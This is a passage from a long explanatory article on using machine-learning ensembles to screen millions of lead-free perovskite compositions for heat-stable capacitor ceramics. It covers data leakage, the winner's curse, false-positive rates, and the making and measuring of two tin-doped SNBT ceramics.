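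When Ahmad and colleagues predicted ZT directly, their linear models reached an R² of about 0.33, and a random forest of 500 trees reached 0.73. R² is the share of the variation in the measurements that a model accounts for, and a perfect score is 1. The forest's average error was 0.104, while the average ZT in the dataset is 0.35.

An ordinary random forest averages training values, so it can't predict a dielectric constant above the highest one it was trained on. This is a weakness in a search for record-breaking materials, but not for a target of about 3,400, which many known ferroelectrics exceed. However, materials whose dielectric constant is high and also stays level as temperature changes may be rare in the training data, so the forest would have few similar records to average.

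A model with a high R² can also make large errors. Suppose a dataset contains materials with dielectric constants from about 10 to 10,000, and the base-10 logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.8. A model with an R² of 0.93 on that logarithm would have a typical error of 0.8 × √0.07, or 0.21, which is a factor of about 1.6 in the dielectric constant. The model would easily distinguish a ferroelectric from glass, but it could not predict whether a ceramic stays within the 15% change that X7R allows. A better test for that purpose is the error in the ratio of the hot or cold value to the value at 25 °C.

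### Why train thirty models instead of one

The team trains an ensemble of several models on different parts of the data, or from different random starting points, and uses their average as the prediction. The spread between the models gives a rough measure of uncertainty, which a single model's prediction would not provide. The models mostly agree where the training data determine the answer, but their predictions scatter where data are scarce because each model fills the gap differently.

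Suppose a team needs a dielectric constant of at least 3,000 and has two candidates (the numbers are invented). The ensemble predicts 3,400 for candidate A, with a standard deviation of 100, and 3,600 for candidate B, with a standard deviation of 500. B's prediction is higher, but it is only 1.2 standard deviations above the threshold, while A's is 4 above. If the errors follow bell curves with these standard deviations, B has about a 1 in 9 chance of falling short, and A has about a 3 in 100,000 chance.

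Ahmad and colleagues rank materials by the average minus γ times the spread, where γ sets how heavily to penalise uncertainty. For the two invented candidates, the scores are:

| γ | Candidate A (3,400 ± 100) | Candidate B (3,600 ± 500) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,400 | 3,600 |
| 0.5 | 3,350 | 3,350 |
| 1 | 3,300 | 3,100 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 2,600 |

B ranks first only when γ is below 0.5. The top rank also changed in the real thermoelectric data, where one sample ranked first with no penalty and another ranked first at γ = 0.5, 1 and 2.

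The spread among the models' predictions is useful only if the models disagree more where they are more wrong. Ahmad and colleagues checked this on materials kept out of training. They sorted the predictions into four equal groups by spread, and the average error in ZT rose from 0.041 in the group with the least spread to 0.084, 0.117 and 0.236 in the next three. The rank correlation between spread and error was 0.58, where 1 would mean that both put the materials in the same order. So the spread is a useful warning but a poor estimate of the error in any single prediction. Some of the pattern may also arise because materials with a large ZT leave more room for both disagreement and error.

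A team that uses several models to judge heat stability has to calculate the ratio of the hot value to the room-temperature value within each model before comparing the models. For example, three models might predict dielectric constants of 3,200, 3,400 and 3,600 at 25 °C, and 2,880, 3,060 and 3,240 at 125 °C. The levels differ, but each model predicts a fall of exactly 10%, which is within the X7R limit at 125 °C. If the three hot values were in reverse order, the averages and spreads at both temperatures would stay the same, but the first model would predict a rise of about 1% and the third a fall of 20%, which breaks the limit. A team that looked only at the averages and spreads could not tell these cases apart. Ahmad and colleagues take the same approach with ZT, calculating it separately from each model's S, σ and κ before they measure the spread.

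All thirty models can also agree on a wrong value. If two laboratories report different values for the same formula because they fired it differently, the models could all predict the average, with almost no spread, and be wrong about both samples. Ahmad and colleagues therefore present their spread as uncertainty about the model only, excluding differences in processing and errors in measurement. A team can allow for these by checking how often the test measurements fall within the predicted range and widening the range if too few do. For example, if only 40% lie within one standard deviation, instead of the 68% expected from a bell curve, the ranges are too narrow.

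Unfamiliar materials are a harder problem, especially for tree-based models. Beyond the edge of the training data, a tree returns the value of its outermost group, however far away the new material is. Thirty forests can therefore give very similar predictions for a composition unlike anything they were trained on. *Lead-free piezoelectric perovskites for arterial-pulse e-skin* (2026) recommends two safeguards for models that calculate the forces between atoms: the spread of predictions across a committee of models, and a score that flags arrangements of atoms outside the training range. For ceramics, a simple version of that score is the distance from a new composition to the nearest one in the training data.

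### How a test can flatter a model

Researchers measure a model's accuracy by training it on part of the data and comparing its predictions for the rest, the test data, with the measured values. This overstates the accuracy if the training data contain near-copies of the test data, a fault known as leakage.

Splitting the table's rows at random almost guarantees leakage. If a curve has one row for every 10 °C and the 85 °C row is in the test set, the 75 and 95 °C rows are probably in the training set, so the model only has to interpolate between them. Ahmad and colleagues prevented this by keeping all the rows for each exact chemical formula in the same set, with 80% of the materials for training and 20% for testing. They also left the identity of the source paper out of the inputs, since a model could use it to learn patterns specific to a laboratory instead of the chemistry.

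But their method counts each amount of a dopant as a different material, so it can split one paper's series between the training and test sets. For example, a hypothetical paper might report dielectric constants of 3,000, 3,150, 3,300, 3,420 and 3,500 for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4% of a dopant. If only the 2% sample is in the test set, a model can average the 1% and 3% values and predict 3,285, an error of 15. If the whole paper is in the test set, the model has to work from other laboratories' ceramics and might predict 2,900, an error of 400, or 12%.

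Papers in the Seoul dataset contribute about three records each on average. Under a random 80/20 split, a test record from a paper with three records has about a 96% chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set. If the Seoul team split its records at random, its test error would therefore underestimate the model's error on new ceramics.

| What stays together in the split | What the test measures | What can still leak |
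|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random rows) | Filling gaps in a known curve | Other temperatures for the same sample |
| All rows with one formula | Predicting a new composition | Neighbouring compositions from the same paper |
| All records from one paper | Predicting another laboratory's results | Similar compositions in other papers |
| A whole chemical family | Predicting an unfamiliar kind of material | Little, if the families are truly separate |

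The best split depends on how the team will use the model. For a laboratory filling a gap in its own series, either of the first two tests is fair. The Seoul team mostly used other people's measurements to predict the properties of ceramics it would make itself, so splitting by paper fits its task better. If the search also extends to unfamiliar chemistry, the team should hold back whole families, for example by keeping all sodium bismuth titanates out of training and testing on them. The boundaries between families are not always clear. Ba0.7Na0.15Bi0.15TiO3 is part barium titanate and part sodium bismuth titanate, so leaving it in the training set gives the model some information about both.

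Leakage can also occur before training begins. If a team uses all the data to pick its 22 best descriptors, the test records influence the model. The same happens if the team tries fifty versions of a model and reports the one with the lowest test error. Ahmad and colleagues chose their settings using only the training materials and saved the test materials for the final evaluation.

Comparisons with later experiments need a similar check. *Electrocaloric Effect on Lead-Free Ferroelectrics*, a paper on ceramics that change temperature under a voltage, compares a measured value with an earlier team's machine-learning prediction. The researchers first searched that team's database and found no sign that the measurement had been in the training data. The comparison is loose, though. The measured change is 0.38 °C at 15 kilovolts per centimetre, while the predicted change is 2.6 °C at 100 kilovolts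 per centimetre. The prediction is also for a slightly different composition and a temperature 91 degrees lower. The two results are almost equal per unit of field, but given the other differences, this could be a coincidence.

It is worth checking whether the 448 papers include SNBT, the tin-free reference material for the Seoul ceramics, or a close relative. If they do, the model only had to predict the effect of adding 1 or 2% tin to a known ceramic. Accurate predictions for the two new materials would then be much weaker evidence of how well the model predicts compositions farther from the published ones.

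## Screening 150 million compositions down to 37

The Seoul team next used its trained model to score about 150 million formulas. This list is called the virtual compositional space, and each entry is just a row of numbers. The team did not simulate the formulas atom by atom, and it made only two of them.

Scoring compositions takes far less computing time than simulating them. If an ensemble of 30 models predicted the dielectric constant of each composition at 19 temperatures, one every 10 °C across the X7R range, it would make about 86 billion predictions. A computer that makes a million predictions per second would finish in a day. If an atomic simulation took one hour per composition, simulating all 150 million would take one computer 17,000 years.

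### Building the grid

A team builds a virtual space by deciding which elements to allow on each site, how finely to vary their amounts and how to treat electric charge. Leaving lead off the list ensures that every result is lead-free. *AI-driven literature mining speeds discovery of heat-stable lead-free dielectric materials* does not give the Seoul team's elements, step size or the number of compositions left after each filter, so the example uses an invented grid of similar size.

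Allow sodium, bismuth, barium, strontium and calcium on the A site, and titanium, zirconium, tin, hafnium and germanium on the B site, all in steps of 5%. Each site then has 20 portions to divide among five elements, and the number of ways to do this is

24! / (20! × 4!) = 10,626

Pairing every A-site mixture with every B-site mixture gives 10,626 × 10,626, or about 113 million compositions.

Most of the 113 million compositions have the wrong charge. The charges balance only if a composition contains equal amounts of sodium (+1) and bismuth (+3), because the other A-site elements all carry +2 and the B-site elements +4. That is true of 946 of the A-site mixtures, so about 10 million compositions remain.

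Real ceramics can balance their charges in more ways than this. *Atomically chemical heterogeneity endowing dielectric ceramics with ultrahigh energy storage* describes a lead-free ceramic in which magnesium (+2) and niobium (+5) replace some of the titanium. It has two niobium ions for each magnesium ion, so their average charge is +4, the same as titanium's. An imbalance on one site can also cancel an imbalance on the other. For example, a formula with niobium on 10% of the B site still balances if sodium's share of the A site is 10 percentage points larger than bismuth's.

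The step size determines which ceramics the search can find. The two Seoul ceramics contain 1 and 2 mol% tin, so a 5% grid would miss both. If they came straight from the team's grid, its steps for tin must have been 1% or finer. In the magnesium–niobium study, the researchers made five compositions, replacing 0, 10, 20, 25 and 30% of the titanium. Only the first and last fall on a 5% grid.

But with five elements on each site, going from 5% to 1% steps raises the number of compositions from 113 million to about 21 trillion. To keep the number manageable, a team that wants fine steps has to drop some elements or limit their range, for instance by allowing no more than 5% tin.

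### The filters

The university calls the method inverse design, meaning the team started with the properties it wanted and looked for compositions predicted to have them. The first filter is therefore the performance target. A team looking for X7R materials might require a predicted dielectric constant of at least 3,000 at 25 °C and a predicted curve that stays within the X7R limits.

The next step is to apply physical and chemical limits. A mixture with a charge-balanced formula may still separate into several compounds in the furnace. *Experimental search for high-temperature ferroelectric perovskites guided by two-step machine learning* (2018) addressed this by training two models on published experiments. One predicted whether a mixture would form a perovskite at least 95% pure, and the other predicted its Curie temperature. The researchers made only compositions that did well on both.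 Zhao and Wang's model could now make the first prediction for doped perovskites.

A third filter removes compositions on which the ensemble disagrees too much. Each of these filters can be a strict cut-off, or all of them can go into one score. Datta proposes the second approach for electro-optic crystals. In simplified form,

score = predicted performance − β × spread − λ × penalty

where the spread measures disagreement within the ensemble, the penalty covers charge imbalance, unsuitable symmetry and difficult synthesis, and β and λ set how much each counts. With a single score, a very good prediction can outweigh a moderate doubt. That makes sense for uncertainty but less for charge, since an attractive prediction does nothing to make an impossible formula possible.

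If every filter is a yes-or-no test of one composition, the order of the filters does not affect the final list, and a team can save time by running the fastest tests first. The order does matter if one step keeps only the top of a ranking. A team that keeps the 1,000 best predictions and then removes those that cannot form a perovskite may have almost nothing left, even if thousands of good candidates ranked slightly lower.

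For the Seoul search, the only reported counts are the first and the last. About one composition in four million survived. Jain (2026), in *Machine Learning Narrows Half a Million Perovskites to 38 Solar Candidates*, reports more of the steps for a similar search. Its goal was a double perovskite, which has two kinds of B ion, with a band gap suited to solar cells. (The band gap is the energy needed to free an electron so that it can carry current.)

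| Stage in the solar-cell search | Compositions left |
|---|---|
| Charge balances and ion sizes fit a perovskite | 551,696 |
| No organic ions on the A site | 515,452 |
| Passes the band-gap and sustainability filters | 38 |

The two searches end with almost the same number of candidates, though their starting numbers may not be comparable. The half million solar candidates had already passed tests of charge and ion size, but the Seoul team's 150 million may be a raw count, like the 113 million in the example.

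The solar researchers trained their model on band gaps calculated with a method known to give values that are too low, and they allowed for this when they set the target range. Random errors are harder to correct for than errors in a known direction, because nobody knows which predictions are too high.

### Why the top predictions are too high

If 1,000 ceramics all have a true dielectric constant of 2,500, and a model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 300, the highest prediction will be about 3,470. The ceramic ranked first is just the one whose dielectric constant the model overestimated most.

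*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the average overestimate for equally good items as σ × m, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and m is the average maximum of that many random draws from a standard bell curve. For the invented ceramics, it works out as follows:

| Ceramics scored | m | Highest prediction (true value 2,500) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2,960 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3,470 |
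| 150 million | 5.78 | 4,230 |

The last row is a worst case because it treats every error as independent. A model makes almost the same error for a ceramic with 10% strontium as for one with 11%, so a fine grid contains far fewer independent errors than compositions. But m grows slowly with the number of independent errors, so the overestimate would still be more than half as large if the 150 million compositions had only 1,000 of them.

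Ceramics also differ in their true dielectric constants, so a high prediction partly reflects a real difference. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) traces the problem to work by Harrison and March in 1984 and by Smith and Winkler in 2006, and gives a correction that animal breeders also use. Suppose the true dielectric constants have a standard deviation of 400 and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 300. The real differences then account for 400² / (400² + 300²), or 64%, of the variance in the predictions. Ceramics predicted to be 1,000 above average will be 640 above it on average.

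A threshold has the same problem as a ranking. With the same errors, a ceramic whose true constant is 2,700 has about a 16% chance of passing a limit of 3,000. If it passes, its predicted value averages about 3,160, so it does not look borderline.

A well-fitted model already pulls its predictions towards the average, which can remove most of the bias for materials like those it was trained on. But a search over a large grid goes well beyond such materials. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which the model is accurate and right on average, and researchers evaluate it on separate data, yet the option with the best prediction is worthless. The model's errors are concentrated where data are sparse. They hardly affect its average accuracy, but a search for the highest prediction selects an option that the model has badly overestimated.

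### How many of the survivors are false

Even a very selective model can produce a list that is mostly wrong if good materials are rare enough. Suppose one composition in a million is good, and the model passes all of those but also one in 10,000 of the rest. Out of 150 million compositions, it would pass 150 good ones and about 15,000 bad ones. A laboratory that picked a composition at random from that list would have about a 1% chance of getting a good one.

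More filters can improve these odds a great deal:

| Filter (invented pass rates) | Good | False | Share that is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts that the target is met | 150 | 15,000 | 1% |
| Uncertainty limit, keeping 80% of good and 10% of false | 120 | 1,500 | 7% |
| Independent filter, keeping 90% of good and 5% of false | 108 | 75 | 59% |

The last filter works so well only because its errors are independent of the model's. If the team instead used a second model trained on the same 1,202 records, it would repeat many of the first model's mistakes. If it removed only 20% of the false candidates, 1,200 of them would remain, and only about 8% of all remaining candidates would be good.

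The Seoul team probably could not have measured its false-pass rate from held-out data. A fifth of its dataset is about 240 records. Even if the model wrongly passed none of them, the true rate could still be as high as 1.25%, by the usual rule for 95% confidence (three divided by the number of tests). At that rate, nearly 1.9 million false candidates would pass out of 150 million. A test on 240 records can rule out a bad model, but it cannot distinguish a false-pass rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in a million.

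*From Prediction to Action* (2023) reports that existing data usually give a poor estimate of how good the selected materials will be, because they contain too few extreme materials. The researchers corrected for this when searching double perovskites by stiffness, and could then tell which combination of model and selection rule worked best.

Searches for stable crystals give an idea of how reliable such shortlists are, because researchers can check every shortlisted crystal by calculation. A crystal counts as stable if splitting into other compounds would not lower its energy, so the result depends on which compounds it is compared with. In *CrystalJev* (2026), 98 of 100 shortlisted crystals were stable against one reference list, but only 52 remained stable when the researchers added more compounds. The model had forecast 99.9 successes, give or take 0.3. It was overconfident partly because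 a shortlist taken from a single model's ranking collects that model's errors.

Even by the fuller, stricter list, a crystal from the shortlist was about 30 times as likely to be stable as one picked at random. In a random sample, 5.8% of crystals were stable by the first list and 1.7% by the fuller one.

The share of good materials at the start also affects how impressive a result is. *Proof-Carrying Materials* (2026) simulates a search among 647 possible thermoelectric materials, 488 of them stable. The model alone was right about 79.5% of the materials it selected, which sounds good until one notices that a random choice would be right 75% of the time. It also missed half of the stable ones. An added audit with 130 density functional theory calculations raised the share of correct selections to 85.2% and cut the misses to 37%. It found 62 more stable materials, at a cost of about two calculations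 each. (The paper gives 0.5 calculations per material, which seems to be the ratio upside down.)

Calculations of this kind could check whether a capacitor ceramic is stable, but whether anyone can make it is a separate and often stricter test. In *Material Discovery Bench*, a benchmark for language models from the company Discovered Materials, seven models searched for insulators that conduct heat well. Each model found between 1.3 and 4.0 materials per run that passed the computed tests, but only one material across all seven had a plausible synthesis route. The Seoul team had an advantage because its training data came from ceramics that people had already made, and a candidate close to one of those can probably be made in much the same way.

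### How close a candidate is to known ceramics

A simple measure of closeness is the share of ions one would have to swap to turn one composition into the other. For each site,

distance = ½ × Σ |ci − ki|

where ci is the share of element i in the candidate and ki is its share in the known ceramic. Going from BaTiO3 to Ba0.7Na0.15Bi0.15TiO3 means swapping 30% of the A ions, so the distance is 0.3 on the A site and 0 on the B site. If tin replaces titanium in the Seoul materials, SNBTS1 and SNBTS2 lie only 0.01 and 0.02 from their tin-free reference, SNBT.

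This measure treats all swaps alike, although replacing titanium with tin changes a ceramic less than replacing it with niobium, which has a different charge. Many teams therefore measure distance between descriptors, after dividing each one by its standard deviation so that descriptors with large numbers don't dominate. Murata and colleagues also used methods that place similar samples near each other on a flat map. Plotting candidates on such a map shows which ones are clustered and which are isolated. But reducing many descriptors to two dimensions always distorts some distances, so the original values are worth checking for any candidate that matters.

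Checking each element separately is not enough, because a composition can be within the range of the training data for every element and still be a new combination. For example, the training papers might include barium titanate with up to 10% tin, and sodium bismuth titanate with no tin. Sodium bismuth titanate with 5% tin would then pass the check, even though none of the papers covered it. Most compositions in a large grid are like this. Of the 113 million in the earlier example, only about 3% have three or fewer elements on each site. The rest have four or five on at least one site, and most published ceramics are probably simpler.

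To decide how far from its training data a model can be used, a team can test it on chemical families held out of training and plot each error against the distance to the nearest ceramic in the training data. The team can then set the limit where the errors become too large for the task. Datta's proposal includes a similar rule, which restricts the search to the range where the model has correctly predicted materials held out of training.

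Any such limit depends on the data used to set it. *CrystalJev* tested a filter designed to keep 90% of the stable crystals. The filter kept 88 to 95%, depending on the underlying model, when the researchers set its cut-off using results from an earlier stage of the same search, but only 74 to 85% when they used part of a standard benchmark. A ceramics team that sets its limits on barium titanates and then applies them to sodium bismuth titanates should expect a similar or larger loss.

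Staying close to known ceramics also has a drawback, since the closest candidates tend to be small improvements on existing materials. *Screening 39 billion protostructures for materials discovery* (2026) argues that most materials in the main databases belong to about 8,000 known crystal structure types, so a search built on those types is unlikely to find anything very different. A search over a grid of perovskites is narrower still, because it can only return perovskites.

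Whether to favour safe or novel candidates depends on how many samples the laboratory can make. Suppose a safe candidate has a 60% chance of working and a novel one has 5%, though the novel one would be a much bigger advance. With two samples, the chance of at least one success is 84% for safe candidates and about 10% for novel ones, so a team that plans to make only two ceramics has good reason to choose safe candidates. With 20 samples, the chance for novel candidates rises to 64%.

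### The two compositions the team made

The university's account does not explain why the team chose SNBTS1 and SNBTS2, name the other 35 candidates, or give their predicted properties.

Because the two chosen ceramics differ by only one percentage point of tin, the laboratory can make both from the same powders with much the same firing schedule. Comparing them with tin-free SNBT also shows what the tin does. But they are a weak test of the whole shortlist, because two such similar materials will usually succeed or fail together.

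The team picked two neighbouring materials on purpose, so their success can't be used to estimate how many of the 37 are good. Had the two been drawn at random, their success would have made it reasonable to expect at least eight good materials, because if fewer than about 22% of the list were good, two random picks would both work less than 5% of the time. The two results are still encouraging for the other 35 if those are also variants of SNBT, but for any quite different mixtures among them, the dielectric constants are only predictions, and probably somewhat optimistic ones.

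## Making and measuring the two tin-containing ceramics

The Seoul team compared SNBTS1 and SNBTS2, which contain 1 and 2 mol% tin, with tin-free SNBT. *AI-driven literature mining speeds discovery of heat-stable lead-free dielectric materials* shows the measured curves but doesn't give full formulas, firing temperatures, loss values or prediction errors, or explain how tin affects the ceramic. This section uses recipes for similar ceramics to describe how they are usually made, and estimates how careful the work must be to detect the effect of 1% tin.

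Researchers often shorten sodium bismuth titanate to NBT, so the S in SNBT probably stands for strontium. If so, SNBT is a mixture of sodium bismuth titanate and strontium titanate. If strontium filled 30% of the A sites (an invented figure), the formula would be Sr0.3Na0.35Bi0.35TiO3. If the tin replaces titanium, SNBTS2 would then be Sr0.3Na0.35Bi0.35Ti0.98Sn0.02O3.

*Enhanced Ferroelectric and Dielectric Properties of Niobium-Doped Lead-Free Piezoceramics* describes this family as one of the most promising replacements for lead-based piezoelectrics because it changes shape so much under a voltage. Pure sodium bismuth titanate is hard to use because reversing its polarization takes a field of 7 kilovolts per millimetre, or 7 volts across a layer 1 µm thick. Its dielectric constant also peaks at around 320 °C, far too hot for most capacitors. Adding strontium titanate moves the peak towards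 room temperature, so the strontium content probably affects the curve more than the tin does.

### From powder to disc

Ceramics like these usually start as powders of oxides and carbonates. To make a tenth of a mole of the assumed SNBTS2, about 20 grams, a chemist would weigh out:

| Powder | Grams |
|---|---|
| Strontium carbonate | 4.43 |
| Sodium carbonate | 1.85 |
| Bismuth oxide | 8.15 |
| Titanium oxide | 7.83 |
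| Tin oxide | 0.30 |

SNBTS1 would need 0.15 grams of tin oxide. Errors in the amounts of the other powders can easily matter as much as this tin. Sodium carbonate absorbs water from the air, and if water makes up 5% of the weighed powder, the ceramic will lack sodium on 1.75% of its A sites. Laboratories therefore dry their powders before weighing them.

*Enhancing the Energy Density of Tricritical Ferroelectrics for Energy Storage Applications* gives a full recipe for a different ceramic: barium titanate with 5 to 20% tin, plus a compound of bismuth, zinc and niobium. The researchers milled barium carbonate, tin oxide and titanium oxide in ethanol for four hours, which breaks up clumps and spreads the tin evenly. After drying the mixture, they heated it at 1,300 °C for another four hours. This step, calcining, turns the powders into a perovskite. Without the tin, the reaction is

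BaCO3 + TiO2 → BaTiO3 + CO2

The powder is still loose at this point, so the carbon dioxide can escape. In a pressed disc it would leave pores or cracks.

The researchers made the bismuth compound separately at 800 °C, milled the two powders together for eight hours and added polyvinyl alcohol, a glue, so that the powder would hold its shape when pressed. A second firing, known as sintering, then joined the grains into a solid over two hours. They tried five sintering temperatures between 1,025 and 1,125 °C. They coated two parallel faces of the ceramic with gold to serve as electrodes.

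Researchers normally try several firing temperatures, because pores remain if the furnace is too cool and the grains may grow too large if it is too hot. This makes successes harder to count. Four tin contents, four amounts of the bismuth compound and five temperatures allow 80 different samples from only 16 compositions, and papers tend to feature the best samples. If the Seoul team tuned its firing in the same way, "two out of two" is a count of compositions, and the team could have made many more than two discs.

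Ceramics containing sodium and bismuth need careful firing because both elements evaporate at high temperatures. Losing 2% of the bismuth would leave only 0.7% of the A sites in the assumed SNBTS2 empty, but in pure sodium bismuth titanate, a 2% bismuth shortage lets oxygen ions move through the crystal, which raises the dielectric loss. Many laboratories bury the discs in powder of the same composition to slow the evaporation. For a fair comparison, SNBT should be fired in the same furnace and on the same schedule as the two tin ceramics.

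### Checking the crystal and the grains

X-ray diffraction reveals which crystal structure has formed. X-rays reflect strongly from evenly spaced layers of atoms when

λ = 2d · sin θ

where λ is the wavelength, d the spacing of the layers and θ the angle between the beam and the layers. Researchers plot the reflections against 2θ. In barium titanate at room temperature, the slight stretch of each cube splits one reflection into a pair, at 44.9° and 45.4° for the usual copper X-ray source.

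*Compositionally Graded Multilayer Ceramic Capacitors* tracks this pair of peaks in barium titanate with 1 to 8% tin and a little copper and niobium. As the tin content rose, the peaks moved closer to each other and merged. The crystals were still stretched at 3% tin, but at 5% and above they were cubic on average.

Researchers first need to check whether the tin entered the crystal in the Seoul ceramics. If all the tin oxide in the assumed SNBTS2 stayed separate, it would make up 1.5% of the mass, close to the smallest amount a routine scan can detect, so a scan with no unexpected peaks is weak evidence that the tin entered. A shift in the main peaks is better evidence. Going by the ionic radii, replacing 2% of the titanium with tin should widen each cube by about 0.0034 Å, or 0.09%, which would move a peak near 45° by about 0.04°. However, mounting the sample a tenth of a millimetre too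 high can shift the peak by 0.05°. Researchers can correct for this by mixing in a reference powder with known peaks.

A clean scan also doesn't prove that the crystal is stable. *Thermodynamic stability of the tetragonal tungsten bronze "Sr2NaNb5O15"* examines another lead-free material of interest for capacitors and concludes from annealing experiments that, below about 1,200 °C, a mixture of two other compounds has a lower energy than the material itself. Such a material can still last a very long time at 125 °C because its atoms barely move, but it may start to separate if the furnace cools too slowly.

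An electron microscope shows the grains and pores. Pores matter because air has a dielectric constant of only about 1. For a small share p of scattered round pores, a good approximation is

εmeasured = εdense × 2(1 − p) / (2 + p)

Pores that fill 5% of the volume therefore lower the dielectric constant by about 7%.

Grain size is harder to correct for. Tin can change how fast grains grow, and grain size affects the dielectric constant, so a comparison between SNBT and SNBTS2 could mix the effect of grain size with that of tin itself. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Large nonlinear dielectric behavior in BaTi1−xSnxO3*, studied both grain size and composition in barium titanate with up to 30% tin. They fired their ceramics both in an ordinary furnace and by spark plasma sintering, which uses pressure and an electric current to make a powder dense in minutes, before the grains have time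 to grow. Comparing samples with the same formula but different grain sizes shows how much grain size alone changes the dielectric constant.

### Measuring the dielectric constant and loss

To measure the dielectric constant, a researcher connects a disc to an impedance meter, which applies a small alternating voltage and records the current. The size of the current gives the capacitance. A disc 10 mm across and 1 mm thick with a dielectric constant of 3,422 has a capacitance of about 2.4 nanofarads. The timing of the current gives the loss. The current runs a quarter of a cycle, or 90°, ahead of the voltage in a perfect capacitor, but falls short of that by a small angle δ in a real one. The tangent of this angle is the tan δ in the heating formula. A tan δ of 0.02 corresponds to an angle of 1.1°. The researcher then repeats the measurement as the disc warms in a small furnace.

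The machine-written summary of the study gives dielectric constants of 3,422 and 3,307 for the two tin ceramics. If these are right, the ceramics differ by 3.4%, which is too little to mean much on its own. An extra 2.3% of pores in one disc would explain the difference, as would a 0.03 mm error in measuring the thickness of a 1 mm disc. If discs of the same composition typically vary by 3%, the team would need about seven discs of each ceramic to be reasonably sure that the difference is real.

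A dielectric constant of about 3,400 at room temperature is common in ordinary barium titanate. The achievement is keeping it at that level when the ceramic gets hot. The summary mentions X5R, X6R and X7R ratings, but the university's account does not confirm them. A ceramic that meets X7R also meets the other two, because their temperature ranges lie inside the X7R range. So if the summary is right, the three ratings may belong to different ceramics, and one or both of the new materials may fall short of X7R.

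The account's graphs show the loss as the lower set of curves. Loss is worth checking at both ends of the temperature range because in relaxors it often rises in the cold, where the polar regions respond sluggishly, and in the heat, where charge begins to leak through. *Advances in lead-free high-temperature dielectric materials for ceramic capacitor application*, a review of ceramics for capacitors that work far above 200 °C, lists achieving low loss over a wide temperature range among the unsolved problems. If tan δ rises from 0.02 at room temperature to 0.10 at 125 °C, the capacitor gives off five times as much heat when it is hardest to cool.

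All these values apply to weak fields. One volt across a 1 mm disc produces a thousandth of the field it produces across a 1 µm capacitor layer. Ren and colleagues found that a strong field can cut the dielectric constant of tin-containing barium titanate by 90% or more, which they attribute to the arrangement of its polar regions. A 90% cut would reduce 3,422 to about 340. The Seoul ceramics have a different base and may lose much less, but weak-field measurements can't show whether they do.

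### How well the predictions matched

According to the university's account, the predictions "closely reproduced the trends" in the measurements. The phrase leaves open whether the curves match in height, in shape or in both, and a temperature rating depends only on the shape. With invented numbers:

| | −55 °C | 25 °C | 125 °C | Largest change from 25 °C | Meets X7R? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 3,000 | 3,400 | 3,000 | −12% | Yes |
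| Prediction A | 2,700 | 3,060 | 2,700 | −12% | Yes |
| Prediction B | 3,000 | 3,400 | 2,800 | −18% | No |

Prediction A gets the rating right despite being 10% too low at every temperature, while Prediction B has an average error of only about 2% but gets the rating wrong. A useful report of the match would therefore give separate errors for the dielectric constant and its change with temperature.

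It also helps to compare the model with a very simple rival: the assumption that tin has no effect, so that SNBTS1 behaves exactly like SNBT. A standard score for this is

skill = 1 − (model's error / rival's error)

Suppose SNBT measures 3,600 and SNBTS1 measures 3,400. The rival prediction, 3,600, is then off by 200. A model that predicts 3,450 is off by 50 and has a skill of 0.75. A model that predicts 3,650 is off by 250 and has a skill of −0.25, even though its error of about 7% would look respectable on a graph. The team measured SNBT, so it can calculate this score for both tin-containing ceramics at every temperature.

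The match gives some reassurance about the winner's curse, the tendency of selected predictions to be too high. If the model had badly overestimated these two ceramics, the measured curves would lie well below the dashed ones. Any such error was evidently too small to obscure the trend, at least for two compositions this similar.

### What the tin might do

The effect of tin is usually attributed to its size and its bonding. A tin ion is about 14% wider than a titanium ion, so it pushes the surrounding oxygens outwards and strains the neighbouring cubes. Titanium moves off-centre partly because its empty outer orbitals let it bond more strongly with the oxygens on one side. The corresponding orbitals in tin are full, so a cube with tin at its centre tends to stay unpolarized, which interrupts a row of polar cubes.

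The tin ions are spread randomly, so some regions contain more than others. A region 2 nanometres across contains about 135 cubes. On average, it would have 1.3 tin ions in SNBTS1 and 2.7 in SNBTS2, but about a quarter of such regions in SNBTS1 and 7% in SNBTS2 would have none. This unevenness would widen the hump in the dielectric constant, as the random mix of sodium and bismuth does in sodium bismuth titanate.

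The diffraction results in *Compositionally Graded Multilayer Ceramic Capacitors* are consistent with this, since crystals with more tin were less stretched and had less long-range order. But they were still stretched at 3% tin, which is more tin than either Seoul ceramic contains. Tin could also help by making the Curie temperature easy to adjust, which is why the study's researchers chose it for the capacitor they wanted to build from layers of different compositions.

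Moving a peak can flatten a curve within a fixed temperature range even if the peak gets no wider. For example, if the relaxor formula has a width w of 160 °C and a peak at 50 °C, the dielectric constant at −55 °C is 17% below its value at 25 °C, so the ceramic fails X7R. With the peak at 35 °C, the drop is between 13 and 14% at both ends of the temperature range, so the ceramic passes. In barium titanate, 2% tin lowers the Curie temperature by roughly 15 °C, which matches the shift in this example, but tin may move the peak by a different amount in SNBT, or hardly at all.

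The team could tell the two effects apart by fitting the formula to the curves of SNBT, SNBTS1 and SNBTS2. The hump is widening if w grows with the tin content, and shifting if only the peak temperature changes. Neither result would show whether the tin's size or its bonding is responsible. Replacing the titanium with zirconium could test this, because zirconium is slightly larger than tin but has different outer electrons. Polarizability, which mattered most in the models of Liu and colleagues, also changes when one element replaces another, so size may be only part of the answer.

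A ceramic reported in October 2026 also suggests that a 1% replacement can be useful without expanding the crystal. Osama (2026), in *Machine Learning Guides New High-Permittivity Ceramic for Smaller, Temperature-Stable Capacitors*, describes a barium neodymium titanate in which bismuth replaces half the neodymium, and germanium, which is smaller than titanium, replaces 1% of the titanium. Its dielectric constant barely changes with temperature, and its loss is very low. It is only loosely comparable to the ceramics containing tin, because it has a different crystal structure, tungsten bronze, and the bismuth may be mostly responsible for these properties.

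### How much SNBT had already achieved

SNBT may well have had a fairly flat curve before anyone added tin. If the assumed formula is right, sodium and bismuth randomly occupy 70% of its A sites, which gives the A site a charge variance of 0.7. Tin doesn't add to this variance because it has the same charge as titanium. In that case, SNBT was probably already a relaxor, and tin only adjusted it slightly.

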